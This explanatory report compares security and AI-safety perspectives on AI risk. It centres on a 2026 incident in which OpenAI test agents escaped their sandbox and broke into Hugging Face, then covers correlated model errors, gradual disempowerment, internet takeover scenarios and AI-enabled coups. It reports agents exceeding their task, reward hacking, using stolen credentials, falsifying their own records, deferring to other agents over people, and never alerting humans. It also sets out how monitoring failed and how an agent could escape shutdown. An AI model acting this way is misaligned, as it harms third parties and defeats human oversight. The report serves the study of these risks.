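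OpenAI lost control in May and again in July under the security definition. Neither incident meets the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because staff stopped the tests about a day after the alarm and had stopped all training and use of the internal research model by 25 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses the term in both senses. It calls the attack a "warning shot" that loss-of-control incidents are possible with today's models, but elsewhere treats "real loss of control" as something future models could bring.

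The recovery involved some luck. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an external process ended the runs, but they do not know which one. The attack was fading by the time Hugging Face shut it out, and nobody at OpenAI had noticed it yet.

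### The first reactions

When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, some security specialists blamed the company. Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams, of IANS Research, which advises security teams, blamed a massive failure of control and asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher, blamed negligent containment. He sits on an OpenAI advisory council, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as an outsider's hostility.

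Others worried more about the models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the attack as a warning about what AI systems will do. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against extinction risk from AI, renewed his call for an international ban on superintelligence.

Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, quotes Guido, Williams and Miotti and sides mostly with OpenAI's critics. Klonick, a law professor, objects mainly to how OpenAI told the story, because a company that says its models were too capable to contain is advertising as well as apologising. She thinks the evidence shows an ordinary firm cutting corners, and she wants Congress to regulate what such firms do, with measures including mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment and testing, liability for harm to third parties,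 and security standards for internal red teaming. She points out that most existing and proposed AI rules do not apply to a laboratory's internal use of its models, which is where this attack began.

Opinion did not divide neatly by profession. Sean Cassidy, the chief information security officer of the financial technology company Plaid, called it "the most important day in information security", and Klonick groups him with the people worried about existential risk. The security experts Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan likened the agents to a genie, a comparison that concerns the agents' behaviour more than their containment. A Harvard security researcher said in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that both the security and AI safety communities already knew such threats were possible. The researcher's group had published work the year before on making sandboxes harder to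 escape. Journalists chose to quote these few people, so their comments cannot show which view is more common in either field.

Guido, Williams, Cassidy and Klonick made these comments by 29 July, when much of the evidence was still private. OpenAI first described the secret message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The commentators also lacked the detailed record of warnings in May and June, and the agents' reasoning. Williams presented his view as a strong suspicion.

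### What would have stopped the agents

The August reports support the charge of negligence more strongly than the early critics could have known. Responders already knew on 27 June that an ExploitGym run was using the package server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. Someone could have stopped the run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need. When the server failed a week later, the leaders who handled the incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a blog post from the same day that they "should have". After the reports came out, Williams asked why OpenAI had not been monitoring the tests long before agents attacked anyone outside.

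The test environment's design was also weak by ordinary security standards. Many agents shared one set of credentials for the package server, which made it harder to keep them apart. The server could reach the internet, so an agent that took control of it did not need its own connection. Least privilege would have required separate credentials and much narrower permissions, and defence in depth would have put another barrier between a compromised package server and the internet.

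The reports also correct Klonick's early claim that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". The agents found several previously unreported flaws in the package server and in Hugging Face's systems. A capable defender can miss such flaws, but it can also plan for the possibility that they exist. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about when it rebuilt the server on 6 July, and the agents were back on the internet in less than two days. Klonick's criticism that OpenAI switched off safeguards and put a third party at risk is better supported.

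OpenAI believes that monitoring could have prevented the break-in. It had software to read models' chains of thought, the working text that a model produces before it acts, but did not run it on these tests. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the monitor at detecting these particular behaviours after studying the incident. Monitoring also depends on people acting on alerts, and no one acted on the alert of 27 June.

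Almost all the evidence on this question comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's plans to fix the problems. OpenAI's admissions about missed warnings are fairly credible because they damage the company. Its claims that its commercial safeguards would have caught the agents need more outside checking, since it sells products that depend on those safeguards.

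### What the agents were trying to do

At the end of July, one could still think that the agents had hacked Hugging Face without realising it. Fortune (2026) headed a section "The AI didn’t know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

The transcripts suggest that the agents did not misunderstand their task. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, and Wijk and colleagues found many agents writing in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. They found none that concluded it was part of the task, though they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We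 should continue."

Carreira was partly right about the caution. One agent held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, although it went on using stolen credentials. Another asked the board for permission to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. A third vetoed the message as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access. The veto was odd because the agents were already breaking into computers and the email would have come from a hacked account. A few agents refused to join the attack, but none of them told a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered raising an alarm, and none did.

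The agents had mixed motives. Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to label the reasons for joining that 100 agents gave during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven mentioned learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, 89 finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 helping other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the labels carefully. OpenAI's technical report emphasises the search for solutions more. On either account, this was specification gaming of the kind that OpenAI calls reward hacking.

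The agents also did things that a wish to pass their own tests does not explain. Some gave up their remaining chances so that other agents could learn something. Others dropped their objections when another agent told them to go ahead. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted a message on the board giving it permission and a six-minute deadline. It treated that message as authority to act, although no person had given either agent such authority.

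The finding most likely to worry AI safety researchers is that some agents tried to conceal their actions. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of what they had done, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of it. Nearly all their reasoning about tampering concerned the imagined scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people, mostly at Hugging Face, where some gave harmful files innocuous descriptions. They caution that the transcripts might not have revealed more sophisticated tampering.

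OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing and the more serious forms of unauthorised communication both became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Training had rewarded the model for getting around obstacles, and the model kept doing so when the obstacles were security controls.

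This is limited evidence about AI systems in general. The research model was unusually persistent and did most of the damage, and OpenAI gave some agents far more computing effort than its products allow. Wijk and colleagues did not study how the behaviour arose or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Still, the public model took part too. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and another copied private data into a public dataset, so the incident was not just the malfunction of one unusual prototype.

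### Where the readings conflict

Suppose a bank gives a night guard the keys to every room and ignores two reports that he has been trying to open the safe, and he then steals its money. The bank was careless and the guard was dishonest, and an investigation could report both, although a court might have to divide the blame.

Most of the argument over Hugging Face concerns two separate questions. Guido and Williams were discussing what would have stopped the agents, and the relevant evidence is the missed alarms and the shared credentials. Cotra and Toner are concerned with what the agents tried to do once they had the chance, and the evidence for that is in the transcripts and training records. An investigation could find both that OpenAI should have stopped the run in June instead of leaving the agents connected and that the agents knowingly exceeded their task, and neither failure would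 excuse the other.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked computer infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI added the instructions and supporting software that it uses in its public products. This supports OpenAI's critics, because it shows that the agents' behaviour depended heavily on the conditions OpenAI had chosen. It also supports the people worried about the model, which still needed those additions to keep it within bounds.

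A hundredfold reduction might also leave too much risk. If it had applied to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would have remained. A single agent found and shared the Hugging Face logins and then discovered the first way to extract secrets from the company's servers. But seven agents would have had far fewer others to recruit, and much of what the group achieved depended on its size. OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary, and it has not shown how well the safeguards would work when hundreds of agents encourage each other to ignore them.

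The readings conflict over how long good containment will work. If the attack was mainly due to poor engineering, a competent company should be able to run the same tests safely. If models keep getting better at finding unknown flaws, each repair will work for less time. The rebuilt server's quick failure supports the more pessimistic view, but only for one kind of repair. In early July OpenAI fixed the known flaws and kept the server within the agents' reach. After 20 July it removed the server from that environment, so any remaining flaws matter much less because the agents have no connection to it.

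They also disagree about what the law should do. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to build the means to shut down, slow or suspend their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick thinks a kill switch addresses the fear of an overpowerful machine but not the faults in the company's practices. The record of 27 June supports her, because OpenAI could already have stopped the run that day and its staff saw no reason to. But the bill would also make companies report safety incidents, which is on Klonick's own list. Whether that would have helped depends on whether the law counted agents leaving each other messages on a package server as an incident, even though the people who saw it at the time did not treat it as an emergency.

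## Systemic fragility: shared components and failures that spread

The attack on Hugging Face damaged two companies, whereas a systemic failure reaches thousands of organisations at once because they all depend on the same thing. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail together because they share a weakness. For example, if a hospital keeps both its backup generators in the basement, one flood can stop them.

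Security practitioners mostly look for shared weaknesses in software that many organisations run. AI safety researchers also look for them in AI models, because copies of a few models may come to do much of society's work, and in people, who may forget how to do that work themselves.

### One crop in every field

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, compared the world's computers to farmland with a single crop. Market researchers estimated that well over 90% of personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows, so a worm that could infect one machine could probably infect the next. The Slammer worm had spread this way that January, six months after Microsoft published a patch for the flaw it exploited.

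The report distinguishes two ways of preparing for failure, redundancy and diversity. Redundancy means keeping spares. It works well against random faults, because two machines rarely break on the same day, but it does little against a worm, because the spare has the same flaw as the original. Protecting against worms requires diversity, meaning a spare of a different kind. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer says Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to apply the farming term "monoculture" to computers, in 1997.

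The trade association that published *CyberInsecurity* had opposed Microsoft in antitrust cases, which is a reason to read the report's introduction warily. Dan Geer gained little from the report. He lost his job as chief technology officer of the consultancy @Stake after it came out, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

In Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Michael Gartenberg objected that attackers go after whatever is popular, and that Macintosh users had plenty of viruses when Apple's market share was higher. Popularity explains which system attackers choose, but Geer was concerned with how far one attack can spread. If two systems split the market evenly, a flaw in one reaches about half as many machines.

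A better objection to diversity is that a company running two operating systems has to patch both, and an intruder, who needs only one way in, has more software to search. Diversity is therefore better suited to keeping a society from losing everything at once than to keeping a company from being broken into at all.

Microsoft later found an easier way to add diversity. In 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would scramble the position of program code in memory differently on each machine, so an attack that worked on one would often fail on another. Geer told CIO Insight that he felt "total vindication".

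### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a program that watches computers for intruders. Windows machines that installed it crashed, and many crashed again every time they restarted. Airlines grounded flights, and hospitals, banks and news outlets lost their systems. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, as Doan and Day (2024) reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*.

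One per cent is far from the near-monopoly that worried Geer. But David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, explained in Gately (2024), *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices*, that CrowdStrike's customers include many enterprises that run critical services. A product can be rare on home computers and still be used in most of a country's airports, so market share is a poor measure of fragility.

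CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but computers that could no longer start could not download the correction. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that staff had to fix each machine manually unless they found a way to automate the work. Some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand while they waited. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* reported that a significant number of machines were soon working again.

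The damage from CrowdStrike's faulty update spread much as a worm's would have, although nobody had attacked anything. The usual precaution is to send an update to a small share of machines first and check for problems before sending it to the rest. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to do this. But when an update contains a defence against a new attack, the machines that receive it later stay exposed while they wait.

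### Accidents that the design makes normal

Both fields borrow from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways operators do not expect. In a tightly coupled one, events follow each other too quickly, and with too little slack, for anyone to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture can be held a week later. A chemical plant often has both properties.

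Perrow doubted that extra safeguards would solve the problem, because every safeguard adds another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966 a metal plate that the builders had added as a safety feature came loose inside the Fermi reactor near Detroit, blocked the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Falcon also fits the pattern, as a security product with deep access to every machine it protected. Other researchers replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are also complex and tightly coupled, and that well-trained crews run them with few accidents. Complexity and tight coupling are more useful for identifying where accidents could happen than for predicting how often they will.

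AI agents could add to both properties, since they act quickly and respond to each other. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues at the Cooperative AI Foundation sort the dangers into three kinds. Agents can fail to coordinate even when they share a goal, come into conflict when their goals differ, or collude against the people they work for. On 6 May 2010, simple trading programs reacting to each other helped send US share prices down sharply within minutes, as each round of selling set off more. The exchange's built-in five-second halt in trading of one futures contract helped end the fall. Few other networks of automated agents have a similar safeguard.

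### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose a company runs three checks on its software, and each misses 10% of faults. If the checks are independent, a fault gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 30% of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a mistake in the specification that all three rely on. Those faults make up 3% of all faults (30% of 10%), and every check misses them. The remaining misses are independent, so all three checks miss only about another 0.04% of faults. Together the checks miss about 3% of faults, thirty times as many as before.

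| Number of checks | Missed if independent | Missed if 30% of misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.04% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.00% |

After the second check, further checks of the same kind add almost nothing. To get below 3%, the company has to find the shared cause or add a check that does not have it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for AI models that check work in sequence. It adds that later checks do worse, because earlier ones remove the faults that are easy to find and leave mostly those the later checks are bad at finding.

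In 1986 John Knight and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 people each write a missile-defence program to the same specification, using radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents and ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

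Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. A company that can afford three versions should probably use them, but it should not estimate the combined system's failure rate by multiplying the individual rates together.

### Models that check other models

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade the work of other models, because there is too much of it for people to read. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much second and third opinions add. They showed 400 pairs of answers to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, made by three companies, and asked each model to pick the better answer in each pair.

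Each model was right 91–93% of the time. When one model erred, another erred on the same pair 64% of the time, which is 7.7 times its usual error rate. The majority vote of the three models was wrong on nearly 7% of the pairs, hardly better than one model alone. If their errors had been independent, it would have been wrong on about 2%. We can also infer from these figures that all three models were wrong together on 4–5% of the pairs, compared with less than 0.1% if their errors had been independent.

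Using different suppliers did not help much. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three models from Google. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the three models were right 71% of the time on average, while their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

The weaker models' mistakes were more independent, as Geer would have hoped, but also more frequent. On the first test, Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones. The enlarged panel voted correctly on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok. But on the safety dataset, the enlarged panel did best.

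Other tests point the same way:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.
- Fifteen models answered questions on Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions.
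- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%, so even someone who had measured those correlations would have underestimated the worst case.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The difference matters because companies are replacing human checkers with models.

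All these studies depend on an answer key, and a mistake in the key looks exactly like a shared error, which is a particular worry when 67 models all miss the same problem. Question difficulty also accounts for part of the correlation among the leading models, which fell from about 0.47 to 0.28 when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult those models found each pair. Picking the better of two answers is a different task from spotting an agent that is hiding something. A checker that shares the agent's disposition might see the problem and let it pass, and no test of accuracy would reveal this. Dispositions can be as widely shared as mistakes. Most of the OpenAI agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face.

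Shared errors also matter in practical uses of models, such as hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms judged independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. In the simulation, around 20% got none, even though no firm had done anything unusual, because the models tended to rank the same applicants low.

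### Institutions that forget how to work without AI

Some airlines were able to write boarding passes by hand in 2024 because their staff knew what a boarding pass was for. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose this kind of fallback everywhere, without any AI system breaking a rule.

They begin by asking why economies and states serve people. People have some deliberate influence because they vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but they think the main reason is that institutions need people. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and the customer has money because somebody wants the customer's work. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content.

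If AI systems do people's work more cheaply, companies and governments have less reason to serve people's interests. Firms that insist on human decisions lose business to firms that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect a machine to take, which makes the machine more necessary. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less need of its citizens, and the companies can spend their new wealth on defeating laws that would protect human workers. The economy could grow the whole time. Kulveit and colleagues fear an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence that might leave people unable to afford land or food. They do not think aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would prevent this.

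*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related danger, in which small disruptions wear down a society's resilience until one event sets off a catastrophe. This is closer to Perrow's account, because the triggering event may be ordinary.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. He argues that people notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and he thinks it would be historically odd for a society to slide into helplessness without serious conflict. There are already signs of such resistance. In an article collected in Schneier's *Essays* (2026), Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe opposition to AI data centres as a primary theme in US politics that does not follow party lines.

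Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they expect competition to weaken it. Neither side has a way to measure how strong the resistance would have to be. Jedlička's history shows that new technologies seldom spread without opposition, but the opponents in his examples were people whose work was still needed. Workers whom nobody needs would achieve very little by striking, and the history of past technologies cannot test this step in the argument.

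### Whether there is a way back

Security practitioners expect some attacks to succeed, so they plan for recovery. They patch the flaw, restore the data from a backup and replace what they cannot clean. They assume that the failure will leave intact what they need for these repairs. After the CrowdStrike outage, for example, the company could still supply a correct version of the file, and staff could reach each machine.

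AI safety researchers worry most about failures that leave no way to recover. If people lose their skills, income and political influence, there is no backup from which to restore them. A capable system working against its developers may also attack the means of recovery first.

Practitioners know about that second danger from ransomware, since gangs often destroy a victim's backups before they demand money. Many organisations therefore keep a copy offline. OpenAI encountered a version of the same danger when its agents regained access using secret keys left by earlier agents. But a hospital that loses everything can still call the police, hire specialists and send its patients elsewhere, whereas the safety researchers are thinking of cases where no such outside help exists.

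Whether a failure is recoverable affects how much each field can learn from experience. The CrowdStrike outage was expensive, and CrowdStrike changed how it releases updates afterwards. An unrecoverable failure would leave no chance to revise procedures, so the people who fear one want safeguards before there is an incident to justify them. Practitioners who budget based on past losses can find such requests hard to assess.

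### Mythos and the speed of patching

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws that thousands of developers had missed in operating systems and internet infrastructure, and turn them into working attacks without expert help. Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies so that they could repair their products. But in May Schneier pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, to be about as capable.

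A flaw in an operating system can make many machines fail together once something triggers it, and AI makes such flaws easier for both attackers and defenders to find. Similarities between models might even help defenders here. If an attacker's model mostly finds the same flaws as the defender's model, a defender who searches first will have fixed many of them already.

After a flaw is found and a patch is written, somebody still has to install the patch. In the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, which predates Mythos, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman lists reasons why this often doesn't happen. Sometimes the owners have forgotten the machine exists, or its manufacturer has gone out of business. Regulators may have to approve changes to a medical device. Testing an update against everything else on the network is tedious. The US cybersecurity agency sometimes needs a subpoena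 to learn who owns a vulnerable system, and most of the problems it detects are still there at the end of the year.

Small companies, schools, hospitals and water plants can take years to patch their software and build defences, according to Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*. Neither account measures whether they have become faster since April 2026. They would need to be faster because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI shortens the time attackers need to exploit it.

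Soon after the Mythos announcement, Schneier and Barath Raghavan concluded that the new conditions favor systems whose owners can test and patch them continuously. Web companies already do this routinely, but a water plant may be running a controller that nobody has updated since it was installed. Faster patching also makes another outage like CrowdStrike's more likely, because a faulty update that reaches every machine within an hour can break them all in that time. Releasing updates in stages still makes sense, but each stage will have to be shorter.

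Newman thinks that AI could favour defenders in the long run, because even a perfect attacker cannot exploit a system without flaws. He worries about the period before that. He argues that attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids have stayed limited largely because the states capable of them have held back, and he calls this a "cyberattack overhang". Cheap AI hacking would give the same ability to groups with less to lose. On this view, the small number of disasters so far is weak evidence that the defences are good.

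The security account fits the discovery of flaws by AI reasonably well, because each flaw can be patched and most organisations can restore what they lose. A hospital with a good backup can recover from an attack on it alone, but specialists and spare equipment run short if thousands of hospitals need them in the same week.

### Could AI agents take over the internet?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. According to Gulf News, he described a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, that could cause billions of dollars in damage, and more if AI became more powerful without safeguards. Amodei's company sells AI models, so he has an interest in making them seem powerful, but he gave the warning while asking the industry to slow down.

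Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, replied that the agents in the summer's incidents had done what their training rewarded, in sandboxes with very lax security. That is a fair criticism of the companies, but it doesn't settle how far agents could spread, because Slammer also had no goals of its own and still spread.

John Thickstun of Cornell University made the more important objection, that the most capable models need huge data centres to run and few places in the world could host them. The Slammer worm fitted into 376 bytes and could run on any server with the flaw it exploited. A leading AI model could hijack ordinary computers and use them as tools, but the model itself would stay in a data centre that somebody can switch off.

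Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute described how an agent might get around this. It could move to a cloud provider and either pay for computing power or use a customer's account without the customer noticing. From there it could hack more hardware or find money to rent it. Its developer would have no way to turn it off, but the cloud provider would once it knew what to look for. OpenAI was slow to notice agents on its own network, so a cloud provider might take longer to notice someone else's.

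A failure can cause billions of dollars in damage and still be recoverable. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost over ten billion dollars by the estimate Newman cites, and its victims rebuilt their networks. A takeover by an AI model could be unrecoverable if copies of the model kept running out of reach and attacked again during the repairs. Thickstun said he would find the fear more realistic if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. Researchers can test whether models can do this, and the result could change as models need less hardware and more data centres open.

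## Concentration of power and restricted access

If only a few data centres can run the most capable AI models, their operators can switch off a dangerous model, but they can also decide who gets to use these models. Security practitioners have argued for more than thirty years about how much control of this kind anyone should have over a shared technology, mostly in disputes about encryption.

### The encryption disputes

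Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed putting the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed, into American telephones. The chip would encrypt calls, and the government would keep a copy of its key, split between two agencies so that neither could listen in alone.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw the following year. Every call began with a block of data from which the police could recover the key, and the receiving phone would not work unless the block carried a correct checksum. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, then make an encrypted call that the police could not read. Few people wanted the phones anyway, and the government gave up on the chip.

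In the same years the US classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books, and readers abroad could scan it back into a computer. Browser makers obeyed the rules by shipping weaker encryption to foreign customers. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but many web servers still accepted the weaker encryption. In 2015 researchers showed that an eavesdropper could trick some up-to-date browsers into using it.

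By then Apple had begun encrypting iPhones in a way that Apple could not undo. The FBI wanted exceptional access, a guaranteed way for the government to read encrypted data. Fifteen cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze and Bruce Schneier, argued against this in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). They pointed out that good systems delete a key after each conversation so that a thief cannot use it to read years of old messages, while exceptional access would require keeping the keys. It would also make the software more complicated, and so more likely to have flaws. Whoever stored the keys would be a target for spies and criminals, and hackers had just stolen the personnel records of millions of employees from the US government.

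Practitioners' worry about exceptional access had a precedent in Greece, where in 2004 and 2005 intruders used wiretapping functions meant for the police to listen to about a hundred mobile phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024 Chinese hackers got into American phone companies, including the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Many practitioners concluded that whoever holds exceptional access might abuse it or have it stolen.

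### Schneier and Sanders on corporate power

Schneier now worries about a different set of powerful institutions, AI companies. He often writes about AI and democracy with the data scientist Nathan Sanders. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) call the concentration of power and wealth in these companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". They support people who protest against data centres, but they think the companies can lose many of those fights and still take over whole industries. They cite Saline Township, Michigan, a community of 3,000 residents where officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued and got a settlement that let them build it.

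Schneier and Sanders want states to regulate AI. They also want a tax on AI computation, public funding of election campaigns so that candidates depend less on corporate money, and "Public AI", meaning models developed under public control. In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier also calls for stronger antitrust enforcement and gives the Swiss model Apertus as an example of Public AI. Swiss public institutions trained it on public computers, using data they had checked was licensed for training.

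These remedies address monopoly and lobbying, which are already visible. Political groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of the "AI safety" question in a New York congressional primary. In a piece from 25 November 2026, included in Schneier's *Essays in the Category "AI and Large Language Models"*, he and Sanders say AI companies and their supporters spent hundreds of millions on that year's elections. They criticise the Democrats for having no compelling plan for AI.

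Schneier and Sanders also think the two companies' disagreement about safety is mostly marketing, since both profit if people believe their products are powerful enough to be dangerous. They may be right about the companies' motives, but those motives are little evidence of how dangerous the products are. Companies can profit from fear of a real danger, as smoke alarm makers do with fire.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for attacks on machine-learning models, is less inclined to set the two concerns against each other. *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) lists his worries roughly in order of how capable the models would need to be. The list starts with cheap phishing and mass surveillance, then moves to mistakes that are small individually but huge in total, and then to job losses and the concentration of wealth and power. It later includes lone people who use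 AI to make a biological weapon, and it ends with AI systems that wipe out humanity.

He illustrates the concentration of wealth with taxis. Uber passes much of each fare to a driver, but Waymo's cars are driverless, so no driver gets a share. Waymo's weekly trips rose from 10,000 in November 2023 to 150,000 in November 2024.

Carlini considers extinction less likely than the other harms and expects it later, if at all, so he thinks rules against the nearer harms would also help prevent it. He admits that this reasoning fails if models go from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks. He wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic.

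### What Schneier has said about extinction

People on both sides of the argument can quote Schneier. In his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, he called fear of AI a mirror of our own society and expected to see any new security risks long before they arrived. In May 2023 he signed a Center for AI Safety statement that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Within days, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the statement as saying that AI deserved about as much attention as pandemics, and he regretted not focusing on the word "extinction". Anyone who cites his signature as evidence that security experts fear extinction should also cite this correction.

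In September 2023, Schneier's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* called AI safety people "doomsayers" and warned that their predictions could distract from harms already happening, though he did not want to dismiss the predictions out of hand. He was later more generous to the best-known doomsayers, Yudkowsky and Soares, whose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. His endorsement recommends their "sober but highly readable book" to sceptics and believers alike. He was recommending that people understand the argument, which does not mean he accepted its conclusion.

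His view of what AI agents might do has changed more. In *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, written in June 2026, Schneier compares capable models to genies that grant a wish in a way the wisher never wanted, and calls this "a species-level problem". In a CyberScoop article of 9 November, adapted from a talk he gave in August, he recalls that in 2021 he began writing about AI systems hacking on their own, which he then thought was mostly still science fiction. He now sees it happening more and more. An AI safety researcher would recognise this concern, but Schneier does not predict extinction, and when he calls something existential, he means existential for the companies.

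### Ruling without other people's help

AI safety researchers' account of concentrated power is less about markets. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) of the research nonprofit Forethought ask how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. They start from the premise, stated in the paper's summary, that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers have to carry out orders and civil servants have to run the government, and if enough of them refuse, the coup fails. AI systems better than the top human experts at planning, weapons development and hacking could do much of that work without refusing. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and that established democracies are not immune.

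Carlini makes the same argument in political science terms. A ruler has to keep a "winning coalition" happy. In a dictatorship, that coalition is often 10–20% of the population, and AI could shrink it to almost nobody. He adds that this is well outside his field.

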